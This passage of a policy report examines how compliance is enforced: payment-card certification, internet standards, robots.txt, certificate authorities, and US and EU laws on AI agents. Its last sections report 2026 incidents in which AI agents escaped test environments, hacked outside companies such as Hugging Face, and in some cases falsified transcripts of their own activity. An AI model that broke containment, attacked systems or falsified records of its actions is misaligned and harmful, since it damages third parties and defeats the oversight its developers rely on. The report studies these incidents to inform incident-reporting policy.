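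The team then ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have prevented certification. The most common problem, on 63% of the sites, was not checking that scripts loaded from elsewhere had not been altered. A tampered script can steal card details, but an attacker first has to tamper with it. Only 14% of the sites sent sensitive information unencrypted, and 5% exposed a database port. The researchers also assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks are supposed to demand one. Some merchants may never have sent their bank a report, in which case the banks were at fault, not the scanners.

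The questionnaire is an even weaker check. The most comprehensive version for merchants has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could check only 31 of the answers. For the rest, the bank has to trust the merchant or send someone to check.

### Why the checks are weak

The merchant pays for the security check and chooses who does it. A strict scanning company finds more problems, which annoys its customers and may lose them to a lenient competitor. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it updates its tests of scanning companies and routinely warns or removes companies after feedback from customers, but merchants have little reason to complain about a scanner that passes them too easily. A randomised trial of pollution auditors in India tested a remedy for this kind of conflict of interest.

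Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, found the same conflict in the certification of payment equipment, which is separate from PCI DSS. Manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories that tested their products. Laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. Governments could revoke a laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no government that had done so.

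One of their examples was a device on which shoppers typed their PINs. Its makers advertised that it had passed a recognised security evaluation, but a criminal could defeat it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs. Murdoch and colleagues asked which laboratory had evaluated the device, but they could not find out and were refused the report. Because the laboratory's name was secret, nobody could discipline it. It later emerged that no government certification body had been involved, although the recognised scheme required one.

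Their other main example is closer to the problem with AI agents. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device that protects banks' encryption keys, had earned the highest available security rating. But the rating covered only the hardware and its core software, and a flaw in the banking software that ran on top let an insider extract the keys. Similarly, a certificate for an AI model would not show that an agent built on it was safe once a deployer had given the agent access to email and customer records.

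Murdoch and colleagues also describe who pays when certification fails. A disputed payment may involve a bank, a card company, an equipment maker and a customer, and the customer often gets the blame. Some banks accused customers of carelessness with their PINs, or even of lying, and cited the certificate as evidence that the system was secure. They frequently withheld the report behind the certificate, so the customer's experts could not look for its limits. A bank that can pass the loss to its customer has less reason to replace a faulty device.

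### Has the standard prevented thefts?

The standard has probably prevented some breaches. The intruders at Genesco used a supplier's account that was always on and did not require a second form of identification. Visa and Trustwave agreed that this broke the standard. Following the rule would have closed that route, although determined thieves might have found another.

Measuring the overall effect is much harder. In 2010 Verizon found that companies with breaches were far less likely to have complied with the standard, according to eWeek. This could mean that the standard works, or that well-run companies both pass their assessments and avoid breaches for other reasons, such as better staff. Investigators also search a company much more thoroughly after a theft, so they find violations that an ordinary assessment would miss. If most companies fail at least one control on any given day,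 finding a failure at a breached company proves very little.

Thefts alone don't show that the standard failed either. Target's records listed it as compliant before it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013, and criminals compromised 60 million US cards in 2018, according to research that Rahaman and colleagues cite. The numbers might have been higher without the standard. The card brands applied it to everyone who handles card data, so there is no obvious group of similar businesses outside it to use for comparison.

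Researchers could get better evidence if card brands released their breach records. A merchant with slightly more than 6 million transactions a year must have an on-site audit, while one with slightly fewer may not need one. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so comparing their breaches would measure the effect of an audit on merchants of about that size. It would not show whether the standard as a whole was worth its cost.

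### A price in place of an audit

The card brands took a different approach to counterfeit cards. Thieves who stole the data on a card's magnetic stripe could copy it onto a blank card and use the copy in shops. A chip is much harder to copy, but it helps only if the shop has a terminal that can read it. In the United States, the brands encouraged shops to install chip terminals by changing who paid for the fraud, rather than by making the terminals compulsory and sending inspectors.

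Before October 2015, the bank that had issued a card generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in an American shop. After that date, the loss moved to the merchant's side if the real card had a chip and the shop could read only the stripe. Petrol stations had until 2021 to convert their pumps. Shops could still keep their old terminals. An electronics shop that expected $5,000 a year in counterfeit purchases would spend $1,000 a year on chip terminals, while a café that expected $50 might not bother. As more shops converted, thieves had reason to concentrate on those that hadn't, which increased the losses those shops could expect.

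Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019 at American merchants that had switched to chip terminals. The drop has a clear cause, but the figure overstates the benefit to society. It comes from a before-and-after comparison by a company that promoted the change, and it leaves out fraud that moved elsewhere. A Federal Reserve study found that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud, mainly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so only part of that rise came from thieves changing their methods.

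The comparison with PCI DSS is not entirely fair, because chips only make stolen data less useful in shops, while PCI DSS is meant to stop the theft. But the liability shift avoided the two worst problems of PCI DSS enforcement. Merchants didn't need a certificate, so they couldn't buy one from a lenient inspector, and the record of each sale showed whether the terminal had read a chip. By contrast, Genesco, Trustwave and Visa's employee disagreed about which PCI DSS requirements Genesco had broken.

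The method works when someone can measure the loss and trace it to one transaction, and when the party at fault can pay. Some harms from AI agents meet these conditions, as when an agent buys the wrong goods with its user's card. But if an agent leaks medical records or corrupts a customer's files unnoticed, there may be no agreed figure for the loss, and the victim may not know which agent caused it. Whoever sets the amount must also be trusted to make the right party pay, and the customers in Murdoch and colleagues' cases had good reason to doubt that the banks did.

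### States that wrote the standard into law

PCI DSS is not part of US federal law, but Rahaman and colleagues name three states whose laws refer to it: Minnesota, Nevada and Washington. The three laws work quite differently.

Minnesota wrote one of the standard's rules into law without naming the standard. Its Plastic Card Security Act of 2007 bars businesses from keeping a card's security code, PIN data or full stripe data after a sale goes through, with 48 hours' grace for debit purchases that use a PIN. A business that breaks this rule and suffers a breach must repay card issuers for reasonable costs, such as replacing cards. An issuer can sue the merchant without going through Visa and the merchant's bank.

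Nevada adopted the whole standard, and since 2010 businesses there that accept cards have had to follow the current version of PCI DSS. The council can change the duties of Nevada's merchants by publishing a new version, without a vote in the state legislature. In return, a business that complies is not liable for damages from a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

Washington State made merchants and processors liable to card issuers for the cost of replacing cards in some cases, but protected any business that had passed an assessment within the year before the breach. For this purpose, nobody can revoke the assessment afterwards. Visa took the opposite position towards Heartland. Washington's rule gives companies some certainty about the protection a certificate provides, but it also lets a careless assessment protect a company with poor security. This is a serious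 drawback, given how easily Rahaman and colleagues' faulty shop obtained its certificates.

Minnesota's law avoids this problem because a certificate is no defence under it. Banks sued Target under the law after the 2013 theft, and in 2014 a federal judge allowed their claim to proceed. Target settled with them in 2015.

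## How do internet standards get followed when no one is obliged to follow them?

Companies follow most internet standards because a product that ignores them cannot connect to anyone else's. That incentive is missing when a standard mainly protects other people, and many companies ignore such standards. The main exception is the rules for website certificates. Certificate issuers take these rules seriously because browser makers can put an issuer out of business.

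### How the IETF writes a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's core protocols, including those for routing data between networks and delivering email. Mueller and Yoo point out that it has no headquarters or formal membership. Most of the work happens on open email lists, and participants meet three times a year in different cities. They speak for themselves, although many work for companies with a stake in the outcome.

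Anyone can submit a draft. If it attracts enough interest, a working group takes it up and revises it. The group's chairs decide, without a vote, whether it has reached "rough consensus", meaning that the group has properly considered every serious objection, though some people may still disagree. At meetings the chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, to gauge support without counting heads. This makes it harder for a company to win by sending twenty employees. The chairs then check the result on the email list. Next, the whole IETF can comment, and a steering group of senior engineers approves the draft or sends it back. Anyone who thinks the process went wrong can appeal.

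The IETF's other principle is "running code", meaning that engineers should show that a design works in real software. To reach the highest grade of standard, a protocol needs at least two independent implementations that work together. This test works very well for a connection protocol, because it shows clearly whether two programs can exchange data. It would be less useful for a safety standard, because two firms could correctly implement the same precaution even if it did nothing to improve safety.

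The IETF does not inspect products, certify them or fine anyone. In its 2004 mission statement, it says it does not try to mandate its standards or police their use.

### Why connection protocols spread anyway

A company that ran its mail server on its own protocol could not exchange email with anyone outside, so the private benefit *b* in the compliance condition is enough to make it comply without any penalty. A server that breaks the protocol also fails to deliver mail and its users complain, so mistakes are found without an inspector.

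But the benefit of adopting a standard depends on what everyone else already uses. The IETF published IPv6, a new version of the internet's addressing system, in the 1990s because the old version, IPv4, was going to run out of addresses. About three decades later, only around half of Google's users reached it over IPv6. A network that switched early gained little, since it still had to support IPv4 to reach networks that hadn't switched.

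### Filtering forged addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries the addresses of its sender and its recipient. Routers need only the recipient's address to deliver it, so a computer can usually give a false sender address. Attackers use this to knock websites offline. They send short queries to thousands of public servers and give the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send much longer replies to the victim, which overload its connection. Because the traffic comes from these servers, the victim has trouble tracing the attacker.

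The attacker's own network could easily stop this, because it has a record of the addresses assigned to each customer and can drop any outgoing packet that carries a different source address. Ferguson and Senie (2000) recommended this filtering in *Network Ingress Filtering*, which the IETF published as Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38).

Filtering mostly benefits other networks, and a network that filters remains just as exposed to attacks from those that don't. Its engineers also have to set up the filters and keep them current, and a mistake can cut off a paying customer, especially one that connects through two providers.

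It is hard to tell how many networks follow the advice. In January 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues tested outgoing filters on about 2,600 IPv4 networks and found that only 11.0% consistently blocked forged packets, while 85.8% never did (*Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, 2026). CAIDA, an internet research group, gives volunteers a program that tries to send forged packets from their own connections. Its *State of IP Spoofing* reports that 575 of 777 IPv4 networks (74%) blocked the forgeries over a year of tests.

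Much of the gap comes from how each team finds its networks. One of Wang and colleagues' methods relies on misconfigured devices and can only identify networks that fail to filter, because a network that filters returns no answer and drops out of the sample. About half of the IPv4 address blocks that Wang and colleagues tested were also from Brazil and India, where filtering was rare. CAIDA's volunteers probably bias the result in the other direction, since people who care about security are more likely to run the test. The choice of method matters a lot. For IPv6, where only tests from inside a network work, Wang and colleagues found filtering on 80.5% of networks. The true IPv4 figure could be almost anywhere between 11% and 74%.

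There is little sign that filtering has become more common. The researchers who built the volunteer test estimated in a post for the Internet Society (2013) that about 25% of networks let forged packets out. The figure in CAIDA's recent results is 26%, although the two groups of volunteers differ. Even if the optimistic figure is right, attackers can still send forged packets, because they need only one network that doesn't filter.

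The lack of a private benefit may not be the whole explanation. A network can also filter forged packets arriving from outside, which protects its own machines. *Why is Source Address Validation still a problem?* (2023), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes how an attacker could use a single forged packet to take over the domain name of a company whose network lacked this filter. Yet Wang and colleagues found no incoming filtering at all on two-thirds of IPv4 networks. Some operators presumably don't know about the problem or never get round to fixing it.

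### Attempts to raise adoption

MANRS, a voluntary programme for network operators, asks its members to follow good security practices. Wang and colleagues found that 37.5% of its members consistently blocked outgoing traffic with forged source addresses, compared with 10.1% of other networks. Careful operators are more likely to join, so the programme may not have caused the difference. It recommends this filtering but doesn't require it, so more than half of the members tested never blocked forged traffic. Only 1.6% of networks are members.

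CAIDA tries publicity by sending network engineers' mailing lists a monthly report naming networks that let forged packets out. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026), which covers the United States and Canada, listed six networks that appeared to have fixed the problem that month. Some might have fixed it without the publicity.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Lone, Frik and colleagues, reported in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*. They sent different kinds of notification to operators whose networks lacked the filter, and none to a control group. No type of notification significantly increased filtering. Earlier studies without a control group had been more encouraging, probably because some operators would have fixed the problem anyway.

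### Asking robots to stay out

A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. The file lists visitors by their self-declared names, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler. The convention dates from 1994, and the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. A bot that ignores the file can still load the page. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) quotes the standard's statement that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

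Kim, Bock and colleagues ran a controlled test on one of their university's websites for *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). They recorded how bots behaved under the site's usual, permissive robots.txt file, then posted three stricter versions for two weeks each. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second confined most bots to one part of the site, and the third told most of them to stay out entirely. Average compliance was 62% with the first version, 31% with the second and 26% with the third. The 62% somewhat overstates the first version's effect, because many bots had already waited 30 seconds between pages under the permissive file.

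The averages conceal large differences between companies. The table gives the share of each bot's behaviour that complied.

| Bot | Company | Had promised to comply? | Wait 30 seconds | One part of site only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
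| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Some apparent violations may have innocent causes. A bot may be working from an old copy of robots.txt, and other scrapers sometimes use a well-known bot's name. Either could help explain Applebot's poor score, since *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that Applebot and six other large crawlers obeyed the file. Bytespider read the file and ignored it in that study too. Less prominent operators did much worse, with 20 of 23 third-party crawlers never fetching the file.

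Reputation probably explains this pattern. Journalists and researchers watch OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies face lawsuits over their use of other people's writing, so breaking a public promise could hurt them. Few people have heard of the smaller crawlers, so their operators have less reputation to lose.

Agents have weakened even the large companies' promises to obey robots.txt. When a user asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User bot may fetch a page to answer it. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, OpenAI removed the language about complying with robots.txt from the bot's documentation in December 2025. OpenAI reasons that the rules may not apply because a person has asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same position for its equivalent bot, and Google documents that its agent generally ignores the file. Anthropic says that all its bots obey it. OpenAI has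 a point, since nobody expects an ordinary browser to check robots.txt, but an agent can open dozens of pages for one request without anyone seeing the advertisements that pay for them.

TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI firms for access, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in late 2024. By the last quarter of 2025 the figure was 30%, and 42% for ChatGPT-User, according to Digiday. TollBit has a commercial interest in high numbers, and it counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator promised to obey robots.txt. Still, ChatGPT-User had stayed out completely when Kim and colleagues asked it to in early 2025. OpenAI's commitment was voluntary, so the company could drop it by editing a web page.

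Site owners often cannot tell who is visiting. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed different invented facts to each visitor. They asked chatbots about the sites, and the facts in each answer revealed which visitor had collected them. Of the 18 chatbots that gave usable answers, six repeated facts shown only to visitors posing as ordinary browsers. Ten drew on pages collected by search engines' crawlers, so site owners might have to leave search results to keep their content out of those chatbots. Twelve kept repeating the facts after the researchers took some sites offline and blocked all bots from the rest. The chatbots could have used copies from before the block, so this doesn't prove that the bots broke the rules.

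US courts have not reliably imposed the obligations that voluntary standards lack. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had obtained against a shopping agent, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to have the agent identify itself to the retailer's website.

A company that handles a site's traffic can enforce the site's requests by blocking bots. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would block agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its network, though owners can change the setting. Cloudflare can also withdraw a bot's "Verified" status if it abuses a site's stated preferences, which Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with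 teeth". These measures work only on bots that Cloudflare can recognise, which is one reason engineers are working on signed identities for agents.

### Why certificate issuers obey their rules

A website's certificate links its domain name to an encryption key. It assures a visitor to a bank's website that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, sell certificates or give them away. A careless issuer endangers everyone because any trusted issuer can create a certificate for any website. In 2011, someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created a false certificate for Google, which had never been DigiNotar's customer. Spies could use the certificate to read Iranians' email.

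The CA/Browser Forum, an industry consortium of issuers and browser makers, writes the rules. They cover matters such as how an issuer must check that a customer controls a domain, and how quickly it must cancel a faulty certificate. A new rule needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers that vote and more than half of the browser makers. The Forum itself cannot punish anyone. Its rules bind because of what happens when someone opens a website:

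1. The site sends its certificate to the browser.
2. The browser checks which issuer signed it.
3. It looks for that issuer on a list of trusted issuers, which the browser maker or the maker of the operating system controls.
4. If the issuer is on the list, the page opens normally. If not, the visitor sees a full-page warning, and most people turn back.

Browser makers require issuers to follow the Forum's rules to stay on the list. They can remove an issuer with a software update, without getting a court order or collecting a fine. If a major browser removes an issuer, no commercial website can realistically use that issuer's certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of its removal.

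### Certificate logs

Issuers must also pass regular audits, but they choose and pay their own auditors, as merchants do in the card system. Public logs provide a check that doesn't depend on the auditors.

An issuer sends each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp proving it received the certificate. Chrome has required these timestamps for new certificates since 2018, and Apple and Mozilla have since adopted similar requirements. An issuer could keep a certificate out of the logs, but browsers would reject it.

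Each log computes a short digital fingerprint from all its entries. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the fingerprint, so anyone who had saved the earlier one could detect the tampering. The logs are open to everyone, so Google can search them for certificates in its own name, and any researcher can look for certificates that break the Forum's rules.

A log entry is proof that a certificate exists, but not that the issuer checked the customer properly. The owner of a small website may never look at the logs, so a false certificate in the site's name could go unnoticed.

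### The removal of Symantec

By Google's estimate, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in 2015. That September, Google found in the logs that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec said employees had created them for internal tests, and it fired some of those responsible. Its first report listed 23 test certificates. Google found several more in the logs within a few minutes, and Symantec eventually admitted to another 164 for real websites and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, well before it required this of other issuers.

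In January 2017, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates in the logs. An investigation then showed that Symantec had let partner companies approve certificates without adequate supervision. In March, Google said that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt and proposed to gradually withdraw trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec called the figure exaggerated and said that 127 certificates were improper.

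Symantec lost the argument, and in August 2017 it agreed to sell its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Chrome stopped trusting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, 19 months after Google's first proposal. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had also planned to finish in October but waited until December because more than 1% of the top million websites had still not replaced their certificates.

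### The removal of Entrust

Entrust was a smaller certificate issuer with many corporate customers. On 27 June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, describing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates*, by Entrust's competitor Sectigo, points to long delays in cancelling faulty certificates. In one case that year, Entrust issued about 26,000 certificates without a link the rules required, and it resisted cancelling them on time because the error did not make them unsafe. Entrust had two chances to explain itself before the decision, according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024).

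Google gave about four and a half months' notice before Chrome began rejecting Entrust certificates timestamped after 11 November 2024. DigiCert lists cut-off dates of 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. In January 2025, Entrust agreed to sell its public certificate business to Sectigo.

Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates until they expired, because it could tell from the log timestamps which ones were old. Entrust therefore lost its future sales, but its customers had time to find another issuer. Visa had no similarly gentle way to cut off the payments processor Heartland.

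### The difference in incentives

A hypothetical example shows why issuers behave differently from network operators. Suppose an issuer's certificate business is worth $100 million, and following the rules properly costs it $3 million a year but brings in $0.5 million of extra sales. The issuer will follow the rules if doing so reduces its annual chance of removal by more than 2.5 percentage points. The logs make a reduction of that size plausible, because strangers can use them to find many kinds of breach at almost no cost.

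Suppose that filtering forged addresses would cost a network operator $50,000 a year and save it $5,000 in complaints, while appearing on CAIDA's public list for not filtering would cost it $20,000 in embarrassment. Even if CAIDA caught it every time, the operator would save $25,000 by not filtering. Better detection doesn't help much when the penalty is so small, which fits the disappointing results of the notification trial. The IETF can't raise the penalty, and it usually has no cheap way to detect a breach.

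Removing a certificate issuer from browsers' trusted lists is too severe a penalty for a single minor breach, so an issuer can break the rules repeatedly before it is removed, as Entrust did for six years. Certificates are unusually easy to police because each one is a public file that the browser checks before every visit. But if an AI agent misuses customer records inside a company's own systems, there is no public file for outsiders to inspect and no browser to block the misuse.

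### Who controls the browser makers?

This system gives a lot of power to a few companies, above all Google, whose Chrome browser accounts for roughly two-thirds of web browsing. Google votes on the Forum's rules and decides whether an issuer has broken them. It also issues certificates itself, so it can remove its own competitors. An issuer that disagrees has no independent body to appeal to. Browser makers can also bypass the Forum. In 2020, Apple imposed a shorter maximum lifetime for certificates after issuers had voted the idea down.

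The EU has tried to limit this power. A 2024 law requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from issuers that European governments supervise, and it restricts browser makers' freedom to reject them. Many security researchers opposed the law because a government could protect a bad issuer or use one to spy on people.

Defenders of the browser makers reply that these companies share the harm when certificates fail. A browser that trusts a careless issuer puts its users at risk, and those users can switch to a competitor. Google has another reason to care, because both DigiNotar and Symantec issued false certificates for its websites. The companies that scan merchants' websites for the card system have much less at stake.

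Browser makers also suffer if they are too strict, because users tend to blame the browser when it blocks a popular website. This helps explain why Mozilla gave Symantec's customers two more months. The risk of blame discourages arbitrary removals, but it also gives large issuers some protection. A browser maker loses users if false certificates expose their email, but it might gain from removing an honest issuer that competes with its own issuer. The main safeguards are that several browser makers decide separately, and that issuers' incident reports and much of the argument over them are public.

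## What do laws require of deployed agents, and are they enforced?

At the end of 2026, the laws written for advanced AI mostly bind the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Those companies must publish safety plans, follow them and report certain serious incidents. Firms that deploy agents face few rules written specifically for agents, although older laws on negligence, deception and discrimination still apply to them. Authorities opened investigations when agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, but by early December no developer had paid a publicly announced fine under the new AI laws.

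### The American state laws

The United States has no federal law on the safety of advanced models. In 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft of one. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the laws that states have already passed.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency office (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months,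 though Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page notes that a developer may set another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 lets companies decide what goes in their safety frameworks. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, legislating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence for later rules by having companies disclose what they do while government checks their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

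Verification is the weaker part of California's SB 53. ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot compare a company's report with what they know.

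Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The final maximum penalty was $1 million per violation.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in March 2026 brought it "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, though New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline than California's and is overseen by a new office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that states and countries still disagree on definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation.

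| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties on the largest models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

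The American penalties are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. If proper testing costs that developer $5 million a year, avoiding a single Californian fine would not justify the expense, even if the state were certain to impose it. Developers still have some reason to comply, because fines for several violations could add up and bad publicity may cost more than the fine.

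### How the EU's rules reach agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from an AI system, which is a product built on a model. An agent is normally a system, so the company that built the model has one set of duties, and another set covers the agent.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

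The EU AI Act's rules for the agent itself depend mostly on how it is used. Since February 2025 the Act has banned a few practices, including harmful manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since August 2026 providers have also had to ensure that people who interact with their systems know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That rule helps people who receive phone calls from agents, but it does less for website owners, because an agent that browses a site may interact only with the site's software.

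The most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" uses. A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants, for example, would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the agent, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. Singapore's guide recommends similar measures. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts.

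Even after 2027, many agents will fall outside the high-risk list. An agent that pays a company's invoices or reorganises its customer files could do a lot of damage, but neither task is on the list.

### Deployers have fewer duties

SB 53 applies to OpenAI but not to HubSpot, which builds sales agents on OpenAI's models, or to HubSpot's customers. State legislators targeted developers of the most capable models because they were worried about catastrophes and only a few companies can train such models. But many ordinary failures of agents come from the deployer's decisions, such as giving an agent too much access or leaving it unsupervised.

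Even a heavily supervised industry like banking can lack specific guidance on agents. American bank supervisors have long expected banks to test and monitor the models they rely on. In April 2026 they replaced their main guidance with SR 26-2, which does not cover agentic AI. A bank that lets an agent handle complaints still has to obey consumer law, but the guidance contains no specific advice on testing that agent and no agreed list of questions for the bank's examiners.

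Laws aimed at large developers also miss people who run freely available models on their own computers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A law with a $500 million revenue threshold would probably not cover the operator of such a worm. Matias and Zhang argue that agents and open models urgently need independent incident reporting.

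General law fills part of the gap. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The same reasoning should apply to agents, because a company is responsible for what its software tells customers.

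Moffatt knew who had misled him and had kept a screenshot. But if an agent leaks someone's records, that person might never find out, and a claim worth C$812 won't cover the cost of much investigation.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and 700 of them took part in the attack. Some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. An internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale that month, also took part.

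Other developers then found similar cases. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. It said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. LawAI also listed the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, among the organisations that had announced serious failures to contain agents.

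Companies made these disclosures largely by choice. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached and government testers. None of these routes depends on a mandatory report reaching the public.

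### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

California has four categories of "critical safety incident", which LawAI sets out:

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises, with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
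4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, which rules out the first three. The falsified transcripts bring the attack closer to the fourth, but a company would have to decide for itself whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. State officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reported break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models also caused no known injuries, so on the same reading those companies probably had no duty to report them in California.

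SB 53's reporting threshold is too high for incidents in which an agent escapes and hacks a company without hurting anyone. A regulator would want to know about such incidents before something worse happens. LawAI recommends requiring companies to report them as soon as they occur, even if they cause no harm, and to report near misses too. A company can easily tell whether its model has attacked someone's network, but it can only guess how much the attack raises the risk of a catastrophe.

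The law also covers only incidents involving a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not revealed whether its internal model exceeded that threshold. LawAI expected more efficient training to soon produce highly capable models below the threshold, and this has already happened. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer operations than that.

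The state would have learned little from a report anyway. LawAI notes that SB 53 only requires a developer to describe the incident briefly, say when it happened, explain why it is reportable, and say whether it arose from the company's own use of the model. The law does not let the emergency office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up, or share the report with other developers whose systems might fail in the same way.

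### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified the European AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, though it is unclear whether the Act required it to. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property seems relevant here, and LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical property. The European Commission interprets the reporting duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code of practice that OpenAI signed has similar wording, but neither document binds a court.

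It is also uncertain whether the Act covers internal models, because it generally applies to models on the EU market. LawAI argues that the Act covers the whole attack, including the internal model's part, because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. An attack by unreleased models alone might not have been covered.

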